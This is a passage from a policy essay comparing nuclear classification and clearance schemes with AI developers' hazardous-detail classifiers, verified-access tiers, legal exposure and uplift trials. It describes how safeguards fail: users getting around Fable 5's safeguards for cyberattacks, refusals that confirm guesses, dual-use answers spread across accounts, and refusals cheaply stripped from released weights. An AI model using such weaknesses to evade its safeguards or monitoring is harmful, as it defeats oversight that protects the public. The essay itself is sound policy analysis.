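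The test also could not show whether the indicators were good. The classifier and the test prompts both came from material the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA checked the results. A high score means the classifier has learned what the agency considers concerning. If the agency had overlooked some kind of danger, both the classifier and the test would probably have missed it too.

Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic describes the indicators only in general terms. It doesn't specify what kind of user the classifier is meant to stop, such as a curious amateur or a state laboratory, or how much help would count as concerning. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a weapons designer could learn from a list of indicators what to avoid mentioning, just as a classification guide can reveal the secrets it protects. But the type of adversary is much less sensitive than the indicators, and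 without it nobody outside can judge whether 94.8 percent is good enough. Missing one in twenty questions might hardly matter if they come from amateurs, who could not build a weapon anyway, but it could matter a great deal if they come from a state program, which can ask more than once.

As Anthropic describes it, the classifier sorts whole conversations into two groups, mainly by whether they concern weapons development or something ordinary like medicine. It, too, sets no threshold of detail, and it leaves the wording of the answer to the model. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company that adopted it would learn which conversations to look at more closely, but would still have to decide how much its model may explain in the rest.

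## Who may have the specifics, and who may set the line

How much a model may explain can depend on who is asking. Nuclear officials have long assigned clearance levels to people as well as classification levels to information, so an engineer with the right clearance can read a drawing that others legally cannot.

### Clearances and need to know

A security clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that the government can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular piece of secret information, a cleared person must also need it for their job. A bank might trust its retired head cashier completely, but he no longer needs to know when the vault opens, and everyone who knows is another person a burglar could bribe or threaten.

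Some clearances require a less extensive background check than others. When the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, the Atomic Energy Commission created a limited-access "L" clearance. According to *Security Classification of Information*, it required only a "national agency check," essentially a search of federal records, and allowed access to Confidential Restricted Data. Under the new classification policy, the Commission could classify most of the information industry wanted at that level, so it could give power companies technical details that it was not ready to publish.

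From 1948 the Commission let people with only military clearances see some Restricted Data, called "Type B," which mainly concerned the use of atomic weapons rather than their design or production. The 1954 Act created a similar category, now called Formerly Restricted Data. A crew that stores a weapon needs to know how to handle it but not how to design one, so the category in effect defines the need to know for a whole profession at once.

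These arrangements had gaps. The Department of Energy's 1997 panel noted that military staff who had passed only a national agency check could get access to most of the 137 topics the panel considered most sensitive. Even a thorough check can't guarantee loyalty. Klaus Fuchs passed information to the Soviet Union that the Manhattan Project had given him.

### A tier for people without clearances

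Some people need sensitive details but have no clearance. The Atomic Energy Act has a category for such cases, *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (UCNI). It covers government information about matters such as nuclear facilities and their security, if disclosing it could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production. Officials may share it with people who need it, such as police officers, but may not release it to the public.

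The 1997 panel found this tier confusing. Information qualifies as UCNI if its release could have a "significant adverse effect" on public safety or national defense, and as Secret if its release could cause "serious damage" to national security. A reviewer could often defend either label for the same paragraph.

The panel also thought UCNI offered weak protection. The label blocks requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but foreign employees of a government subcontractor could see UCNI while preparing a bid. The panel wanted to restrict the label to physical security and safeguarding nuclear material, and estimated that this would cut the number of marked documents by 80 percent.

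A middle tier can be stronger if the people given access are vetted. In 1974 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany moved some information on a nuclear production technology into a "Restricted" tier, which still required a clearance, but one that was easier to get. The United States created a similar label in 1978 to make a plant cheaper to build. It cancelled the plant in 1985 but kept the label until 2000.

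The panel's warning against relying on unclassified controls is good advice for weapon details, which a foreign government might spend years trying to get. It is less convincing for a floor plan, because the police need it and keeping it off the internet will at least hinder amateurs.

### Verified access to AI models

AI developers now also give some people more access than others, after verifying them. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes one model offered under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while only approved users get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.1 can find flaws in software, but the system passes requests for exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and questions about life sciences research to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

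Both Anthropic and OpenAI divide verified access into tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers for security work. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a specialized family of models. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its biology program by September.

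| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
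| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organizations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus some specialized cyber models |
| Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | Organizations | Everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | Organizations that pass a further review | Newer models for "frontier biological work" |

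The checks get stricter as the capabilities get more dangerous. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a professional accreditation or similar evidence. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. OpenAI also checks individuals' IDs and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of their devices.

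The companies have rules that resemble need to know. Anthropic's cyber approval leaves the biology safeguards in place, and it covers only work on the organization's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves other work. Even approved Daybreak users don't get looser safeguards by default. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general-purpose models, limits an organization to the kinds of research in its approved application.

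Developers can also monitor how people use their access. A developer can keep every question and answer, whereas an official who lends out a secret report can't see which pages the reader copies. Anthropic requires this record-keeping by default so that it can look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. OpenAI's biology terms also require the customer to name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Monitoring might catch a trusted employee who turns disloyal, which a background check cannot do, but possibly only after the model has given the answer.

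OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research offers more advanced models. It probably does so because it vets Research customers more thoroughly. If so, vetting and monitoring partly substitute for each other, and a developer could admit more people by watching them more closely.

The higher tiers exclude many people doing legitimate work. Freelance security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue, but it doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol, and individuals can't apply for Red. A testing firm less than a year old can't get Red Team Access unless it has an accreditation or similar proof. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organizations worldwide can now apply for GPT-Rosalind, but the special plan for academic labs covers only US universities.

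Critics with no institution behind them may have the most trouble. Howard Morland, the freelance writer in the *Progressive* case, would probably not have qualified for any of the organizational tiers. People without approval can still use the general models, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that biologists and chemists would be limited to the company's Opus models for now.

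A developer can also help people without giving them access to the model. Anthropic first released its most capable cyber model to organizations it chose, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that about 50 took part at first. By August the company was planning to reach many more through security products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In these products, the model runs in the background and the customer receives only a result, such as a suggested software patch. This works well for users who want a problem fixed, but it is of little use to a student or a journalist who wants an explanation.

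A 2026 proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would apply grades earlier, to the biological data used to train AI models. Most data would stay open, and scientists would need approval to use the more dangerous kinds. Users can't get a model to repeat data it wasn't trained on. But a developer couldn't restore that knowledge for approved users by loosening a safeguard, so those users might need a separately trained model. The levels would also do little about sensitive data that people have already copied.

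### Whether the Atomic Energy Act covers a model's answers

Companies choose to run these programs, but for nuclear information the law may already limit what they can offer. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue this in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Some of their premises are much stronger than others.

The argument begins with the born secret doctrine, under which Restricted Data is classified regardless of who produces it. The Atomic Energy Act supports this, since it covers "all data" on weapon design and doesn't specify who produced it. In the early 1990s, a working group in the Energy Department recommended that Congress remove privately generated information from the category. That change would have undercut the argument, but the definition still covers "all data."

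The next premise is that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, which matters because a model may assemble its answer entirely from public text. The premise rests mainly on Judge Warren's untested 1979 ruling against *The Progressive*, which doesn't bind other courts, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge. If a higher court rejected Warren's view, much of what a model says about nuclear weapons might fall outside the Act.

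They then treat a model's answer as a communication by its developer. James Goodale's 1979 objection that the Act doesn't cover publishing is weaker for a chatbot, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. It is less clear who is communicating. The company might say that the user extracted the answer, and that it is no more responsible than a telephone company is for what callers say, although its model, unlike a telephone line, composes the answer.

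Criminal penalties also require harmful intent or reason to believe that someone will use the data against the United States. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren found that this second condition was met once the government had shown that the information could be harmful. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about such risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were getting substantially closer to posing real dangers in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields.

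This is the weakest premise in a criminal case. A company can believe that its model might someday reveal something dangerous without having reason to believe that a particular user will use an answer against the United States. Treating public warnings as evidence of guilt would also punish companies for testing their models and publishing what they find, while companies that never tested would face less legal risk. An injunction may be more realistic than a prosecution, because the government can seek one against anyone "about to" violate the Act.

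Zhang and Henderson's boldest suggestion is that a model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its answers, might themselves be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

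It's hard to see how a court would apply this to a model that works out an answer from general physics. Such a model may contain no stored secret, any more than a physicist does before solving the problem. Zhang and Henderson raise a similar question about AI systems that do their own research. A developer can't take back published weights, so it would need an answer before releasing them.

They want the government to set clear thresholds and open its safety tests to smaller developers, since private conversations with officials may work only for a few large companies. They also warn that the Act might override state laws on nuclear information from AI. But they doubt that restricting information is the right remedy if ordinary people can get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case, they suggest, governments might do better to focus on later steps toward causing harm.

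### The First Amendment objections

Even if the Act covers a model's answers, the First Amendment may prevent the government from enforcing it. Mark and Scher analyze this problem in a September 2025 paper on AI research and the release of models, and much of their reasoning also applies to answers to nuclear questions. They favor restricting dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

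They doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker, but think courts will probably protect its output as the speech of the person using it. They also note that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information. If courts do protect the output, an order forbidding certain answers in advance would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

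The government could probably meet this test most easily for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what the bomb could do, whereas many of the dangers of AI are still speculative. But to show that an explanation would cause that harm, the government would still have to show that it would lead to a weapon, even though the user would also need nuclear material, equipment and practical skill.

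Mark and Scher think weights are different because they instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people, so courts would probably not protect them as speech. The paper compares weights with the machine-readable code that an appeals court distinguished from other speech in *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, although that decision isn't binding either. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would face less constitutional difficulty restricting weights than restricting answers, though it is less clear that the Atomic Energy Act covers weights at all.

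Congress could instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher think such a system could survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A rule against weapon instructions would probably also need to be narrow and serve a compelling interest, because it targets particular content. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent.

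A threshold of detail should be more likely to pass this test than a ban on a topic, since it still allows general discussion. But the requirement for clear standards is hard to meet if parts of the classification guides are secret, because a company can't reliably follow a standard it isn't allowed to read. A judge may also have to review the decision in secret.

Mark and Scher explain that prosecuting a leak may also mean disclosing further secrets at trial, so agencies often handle leaks informally. If the government sued over a model's answer, it would likewise reveal information by confirming that the answer was close enough to the truth to matter.

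### What the June 2026 order does

The executive order of June 2, 2026 avoids some of these problems because it is voluntary. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, developers may give the government access to certain advanced models before release for a review of up to 30 days, focused on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. The order expressly does not create a mandatory license or clearance requirement.

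The order would help to identify models that need attention, but it doesn't specify how much detail a model may give. Government testers might warn a company about a nuclear answer, for example, but the order gives officials no new power to forbid it. By late June the government had not published the definitions and procedures for the reviews.

Events later that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. The department gave the company 90 minutes to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by citizenship, so it disabled the models worldwide. The government allowed some vetted users back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

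Like a clearance, these controls restricted who could use the models, but they did so by nationality alone, so they cut off a Canadian lawyer as well as a foreign spy. Americans also lost access because the company had no way to separate users by nationality.

### A line set by an agency or by a company

A public agency can claim more nuclear expertise than an AI company. The Energy Department knows what is secret and employs people who design weapons, while a company may not have permission to read the relevant guide. But the company knows how people phrase their questions and where its model's safeguards fail. The government's advantage is also smaller in cybersecurity and biology, because much of the expertise is in private firms and universities.

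An agency is also more accountable than a company, at least formally, though its secret guides limit that accountability. Congress can change its powers, and the agency's regulations forbid officials to use secrecy to hide mistakes. A company can publish its rules, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, but it can usually change them without anyone else's approval. OpenAI's biology terms, for example, allow it to change them by posting an update.

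Neither routinely offers a fully independent appeal. The Energy Department hears the final appeal against its own classifications, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their "sole discretion," though Anthropic says it would do so for activity that violates its policies. A rejected customer can try a competitor, which gives some protection against an unreasonable company. But one company's threshold does little good if a competitor's model gives the same answer.

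Agencies tend to withhold too much. An official who releases a dangerous detail may face an investigation, but hardly anyone notices research that never happened because a report stayed secret. Officials may also withhold information to protect themselves, as they did with records of radiation experiments on people.

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold too little. They lose customers when their models refuse reasonable requests, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a weapon. But fear of a scandal can make a company too cautious. The safeguards released with Fable 5 flagged many harmless questions. By September, Anthropic had cut such flags on elementary biology and medical questions by 85 percent. The Energy Department, by comparison, has five years to review each classification guide. A company under pressure from competitors could weaken a useful safeguard just as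 quickly as Anthropic cut those flags, and outsiders might not find out.

Anthropic's highest cyber tier and its life sciences program combine the two kinds of authority, since the company developed or runs them with the US government. Decisions can then draw on both the government's knowledge of the dangers and the company's knowledge of its users. But a rejected applicant may not know whether the company or the government objected, and so whose decision to challenge.

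## Does the nuclear scheme carry over to AI models?

Nuclear officials leave principles open, withhold the specifics, and share the specifics with people they have checked. A similar scheme for AI models would work only if six premises hold:

1. Explanations do more harm as they become more specific.
2. People who want the withheld specifics can't easily get them elsewhere.
3. Getting from the principle to the specifics takes skill that few people have.
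4. Someone can state the line clearly enough to apply it without giving away what it protects.
5. Someone can judge separate answers together.
6. Developers can find and correct their mistakes.

The line protects very little unless premises 1 to 3 are roughly true, and nobody can hold it unless premises 4 to 6 are.

### Premise 1: more detail does more harm

A laboratory trial gives this premise some support outside nuclear physics. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models whose safety classifiers were off. Participants then worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with nobody to teach them the techniques.

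For one task, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, and 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Another task depended on exact technical choices that the models often got wrong, and the AI group did no better on it. The accuracy of the models' details seems to explain the different results, although the tasks also differed in other ways and the gap on the first one narrowly missed statistical significance.

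A trial of simulated cyberattacks gives the premise less support. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people for the UK government's AI Security Institute and gave half of them access to AI. The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding," meaning some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A threshold of detail would still permit much of this introductory help, and Uppaal and colleagues had already found that general answers are often unsafe.

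Still, people who make a good start on an attack may not complete it. Almost nobody in the cyber trial finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants, though most of the trial's differences in completion could have been due to chance.

A direct test of the premise would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a model that explains only principles, and one with a model that answers everything. The difference between the two AI groups' results would show how much of the model's help a threshold of detail removes. Neither trial had a principles-only group, so their results show how much models help, but not how much a threshold would reduce that help.

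### Premise 2: the specifics are hard to get elsewhere

Much of what a model explains is already public, but withholding it may still be useful because novices appear to do better with a model than with the internet alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

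The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a similar result for writing laboratory protocols. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using the internet alone. If 20 percent succeed with the internet alone, about 54 percent would succeed with AI.

So information can be public without being available in practice. A town library may own every manual on time locks, but they are little use to a burglar who can't tell which one to read. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else."

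When a model withholds a hazardous detail, the most likely other source is now another model. In late 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that openly released models were four to eight months behind companies' private ones. On that estimate, a detail that only the leading models can explain can be protected for less than a year. That may be long enough to fix software that a new model can break into, but few biological dangers can be fixed that quickly.

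Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used a new model, Beam, and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. The developer concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it compared the models only with each other and had no internet-only group. The developer acknowledged that the trial was small and its results were not statistically significant.

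Comparing each model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each of ten successive releases helps a novice 10 percent more than the one before. A trial with 20 people would miss every one of these steps, but the tenth release would help 2.6 times as much as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). In April 2026 Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline like this shows how much the danger has grown. A developer that reports only a comparison with rivals shows how much it would achieve by withholding an answer, but it can always find that its own model changes nothing.

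### Premise 3: crossing the gap takes scarce skill

Someone who knows a principle has to figure out the specifics before they can do harm, and then they usually have to make them work in practice. A threshold of detail makes only the first step harder.

AI is narrowing that gap quickly. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one model beat 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

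Trained people benefit too. In the April report, Anthropic describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a long laboratory protocol. Graders checked for 18 possible failures, any one of which would ruin the work. Twelve people using a new model averaged 4.3 failures, and ten using an older model averaged 6.6. The new model's users did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

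The second gap has been harder to close. In the eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills best by watching. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos employees who had never done such work, also describes a lack of skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people.

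These results leave open the possibility that AI helps in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19 percent of people to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was also higher in the AI group. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

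The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this link in one task and did not find it.

As with nuclear weapons, a lack of practical skill protects the public even if nobody withholds the methods, so the laboratory results give little support for a threshold of detail.

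Two small exercises suggest that specialist knowledge is becoming less scarce as well. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two of three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so neither exercise measures how much the model helped, and results from five or six teams depend heavily on chance. Experts may still be better at spotting mistakes. In separate tests, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward.

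How much a model's help matters depends on who is asking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that lone actors gain information but still lack expertise and practical ability, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they start with more capability, though even a small gain could matter more for them. The paper also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. Many of the studies are also very small, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists some with eight or ten participants.

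A more basic difficulty is that AI models now solve open research problems by themselves. The Nth Country Experiment measured how long capable people needed to get from public principles to specifics. If a model can do that reasoning, the user doesn't need the skill. Leaving the specifics out of the model's training data may not help, because the model could work them out itself.

How much a model can work out for itself depends on the kind of information. It can check a mathematical proof by computer, but it can't measure a fact of nature by reasoning, or be sure that a process works until someone tries it. In September Anthropic still rated its newest model weak at generating novel ideas in biology. Measured values and test results are therefore still worth withholding, but withholding specifics that can be deduced from public facts is becoming less effective. Developers also need to limit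 what a model does, because someone who has an AI system carry out a task may never need the explanation.

### Premise 4: someone can state the line safely

John Manley's problem was that an exact definition of a secret can reveal it. Anthropic found a partial way around this by describing what is harmless. It first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which was closer to a topic ban than a threshold of detail. It then rewrote the rules for the model's content classifier to describe benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on the new rules. A bank could similarly instruct its clerks without revealing any secrets by telling them that they may discuss fees, business hours and how time locks work in general, and should refer everything else to the manager.

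This method works well for ordinary questions about health or schoolwork, but it doesn't determine how much detail to give within a dangerous subject. In August, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, even when professional researchers asked them. Anthropic had defined more precisely which questions fall within the subject, but it had not shown that anyone could separate safe detail from dangerous detail there.

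Refusals might also act as confirmation. Fable 5's users can see when the system switches to the other model. Suppose a burglar thinks four models of lock are equally likely and asks the bank's chatbot about one of them. The chatbot refuses to discuss the right model 95 percent of the time, and refuses to discuss a wrong one with probability *q*. After a refusal, the chance that the burglar has guessed correctly is

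(0.95 × 0.25) ÷ (0.95 × 0.25 + *q* × 0.75)

If *q* is also 0.95, the chance stays at 25 percent, so he learns nothing from the refusal. If *q* is 0.5, the chance rises to 39 percent, and if *q* is 0.05, it rises to 86 percent. Broad blocks annoy honest users, but they also make the secret harder to identify because harmless things are refused too. A developer that makes its classifier more precise may make each remaining refusal more informative.

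AI refusals, though, are usually weaker evidence than an official's "no comment." Most are triggered by the subject of a question, so the user would get the same refusal if their guess were wrong. A model trained on public text also has no official knowledge with which to confirm a guess. A classifier built from government indicators carries more risk of revealing such knowledge, but the indicators Anthropic received distinguish between kinds of conversation, so they may reveal little about which technical claims are true.

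Corrections are more dangerous than refusals because they supply the right answer, so OpenAI's rule against correcting restricted text that a user supplies is sensible. A developer could also hide the switch to a weaker model, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why.

### Premise 5: someone can judge separate answers together

Answers that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. A reviewer who checks a document for this problem has the whole text, knows who wrote it, and can wait until the author has finished. A conversation with a model has no final version to review, and the same person may return months later, use another account, or get the remaining information from a book.

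Developers have records that a document reviewer lacks. Anthropic reviews flagged conversations together to catch false alarms, and this might also reveal a dangerous pattern. But the review covers only conversations that the classifier has flagged, and the parts of a compilation may each look harmless alone, so the classifier may miss them.

Comparing every conversation with every other isn't practical, since a million conversations make about 500 billion pairs. A developer has to decide which conversations to link, and the obvious choice is those from the same account. This works fairly well for users with verified access but poorly for the public.

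No single company sees everything a person asks. In both biology trials, participants could switch among models from several developers. Companies could pool their records, but they would then be sharing what millions of innocent people ask, including questions about their health.

Arvin Quist advised classification officials to judge each item as if the reader already knew everything released on the subject. A developer could instead judge each answer this way, as if the user already had every other answer the model would give. The developer would not have to monitor users, but it would have to foresee which answers are dangerous in combination. It would also withhold an answer that completes a dangerous combination even from someone who wanted only that answer.

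### Premise 6: developers can find and correct mistakes

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's future answers for every user at once. It can't erase an answer that someone has already read, but it can stop the model from giving that answer again. Officials who regretted declassifying fuel reprocessing reports in the 1950s had no comparable power.

This makes it reasonable to start strict and relax later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Judge Warren's point that some mistakes are easier to undo than others applies better here than it did to a six-month injunction. The drawback was that patients, students and scientists got a less capable model for some weeks.

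But a developer can correct only the mistakes it notices. Fable 5's users could see that the system had blocked them, and they could complain. Someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to complain, and usually nobody else sees the answer. Complaints will therefore tend to push developers toward letting their models answer more.

Such mistakes were common in the models that researchers tested in 2025. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those people needed at least three follow-up questions. Aguirre and colleagues say this made them less efficient.

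Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little to correct problems. The AI Security Institute explains that the developer can't repair weaknesses in a model it no longer runs, and that other people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. Testing therefore has to come before release. Princeton CITP wants government tests to cover both open models that may contain nuclear information and AI systems that might reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

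The AI Security Institute also mentions early evidence that developers can leave some harmful material out of training without losing useful abilities. It isn't clear how precisely this works.

### A test in biology: two influenza papers

Biologists tried something close to the nuclear scheme in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made laboratory strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

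The US government had helped pay for the research, and it asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. This recommendation set a threshold of detail, but following it was voluntary because the board could only advise and the research was not classified.

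The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to send the details to scientists who needed them. Public health laboratories in many countries wanted the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. But nobody had agreed who would qualify, who would decide, or how to stop recipients from passing the details on. In February 2012 a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could settle these questions quickly, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

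At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions, heard more about the benefits and risks, and reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained that the meeting had been one-sided. The papers had both appeared in full by the end of June.

The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board had clearer papers and more information the second time. But it shows how much a threshold of detail depends on a middle tier. Clearances and need-to-know rules had developed over decades in the nuclear system, while the biologists had a few weeks to invent a substitute.

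AI developers are in a better position because they already run verified access programs, but they still have to decide who counts as a legitimate user. A laboratory in a poor country may need a flu warning most and be least able to pass an American company's checks.

The case also shows a weakness in publishing only the conclusions. Readers of a censored paper would still have learned that the experiment could succeed, which might be the most encouraging fact for someone thinking of trying it. By then they could already have learned this from the news, and the dispute had drawn attention to the value of the missing pages.

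### Which features transfer

The nuclear scheme's controls on who gets access carry over best to AI models, while the parts that assume a finished text carry over worst.

| Feature of the nuclear scheme | With AI models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving specifics only to people someone has checked | Transfers | Developers can check users and also monitor what they ask |
| Withholding measured values and test results | Transfers | A model can't obtain them by reasoning alone |
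| Leaving general principles open | Needs changing | A general answer can contain the key insight or get a novice started |
| Written guides that list what is secret | Needs changing | Lists of harmless uses are safer to share, but don't settle cases within a dangerous subject |
| Refusing to confirm guesses | Needs changing | Refusals must also cover some wrong guesses and harmless questions |
| Correcting a mistaken release | Transfers for hosted models, fails for released weights | Only a developer that still runs the model can change its answers |
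| Reviewing the whole text before release | Fails for the public, partly works for verified users | Conversations have no final version, and no company sees them all |
| Relying on readers' inability to work out the specifics | Fails where a model can do the reasoning | Practical skill and access to materials still protect the public, but they don't depend on the threshold |
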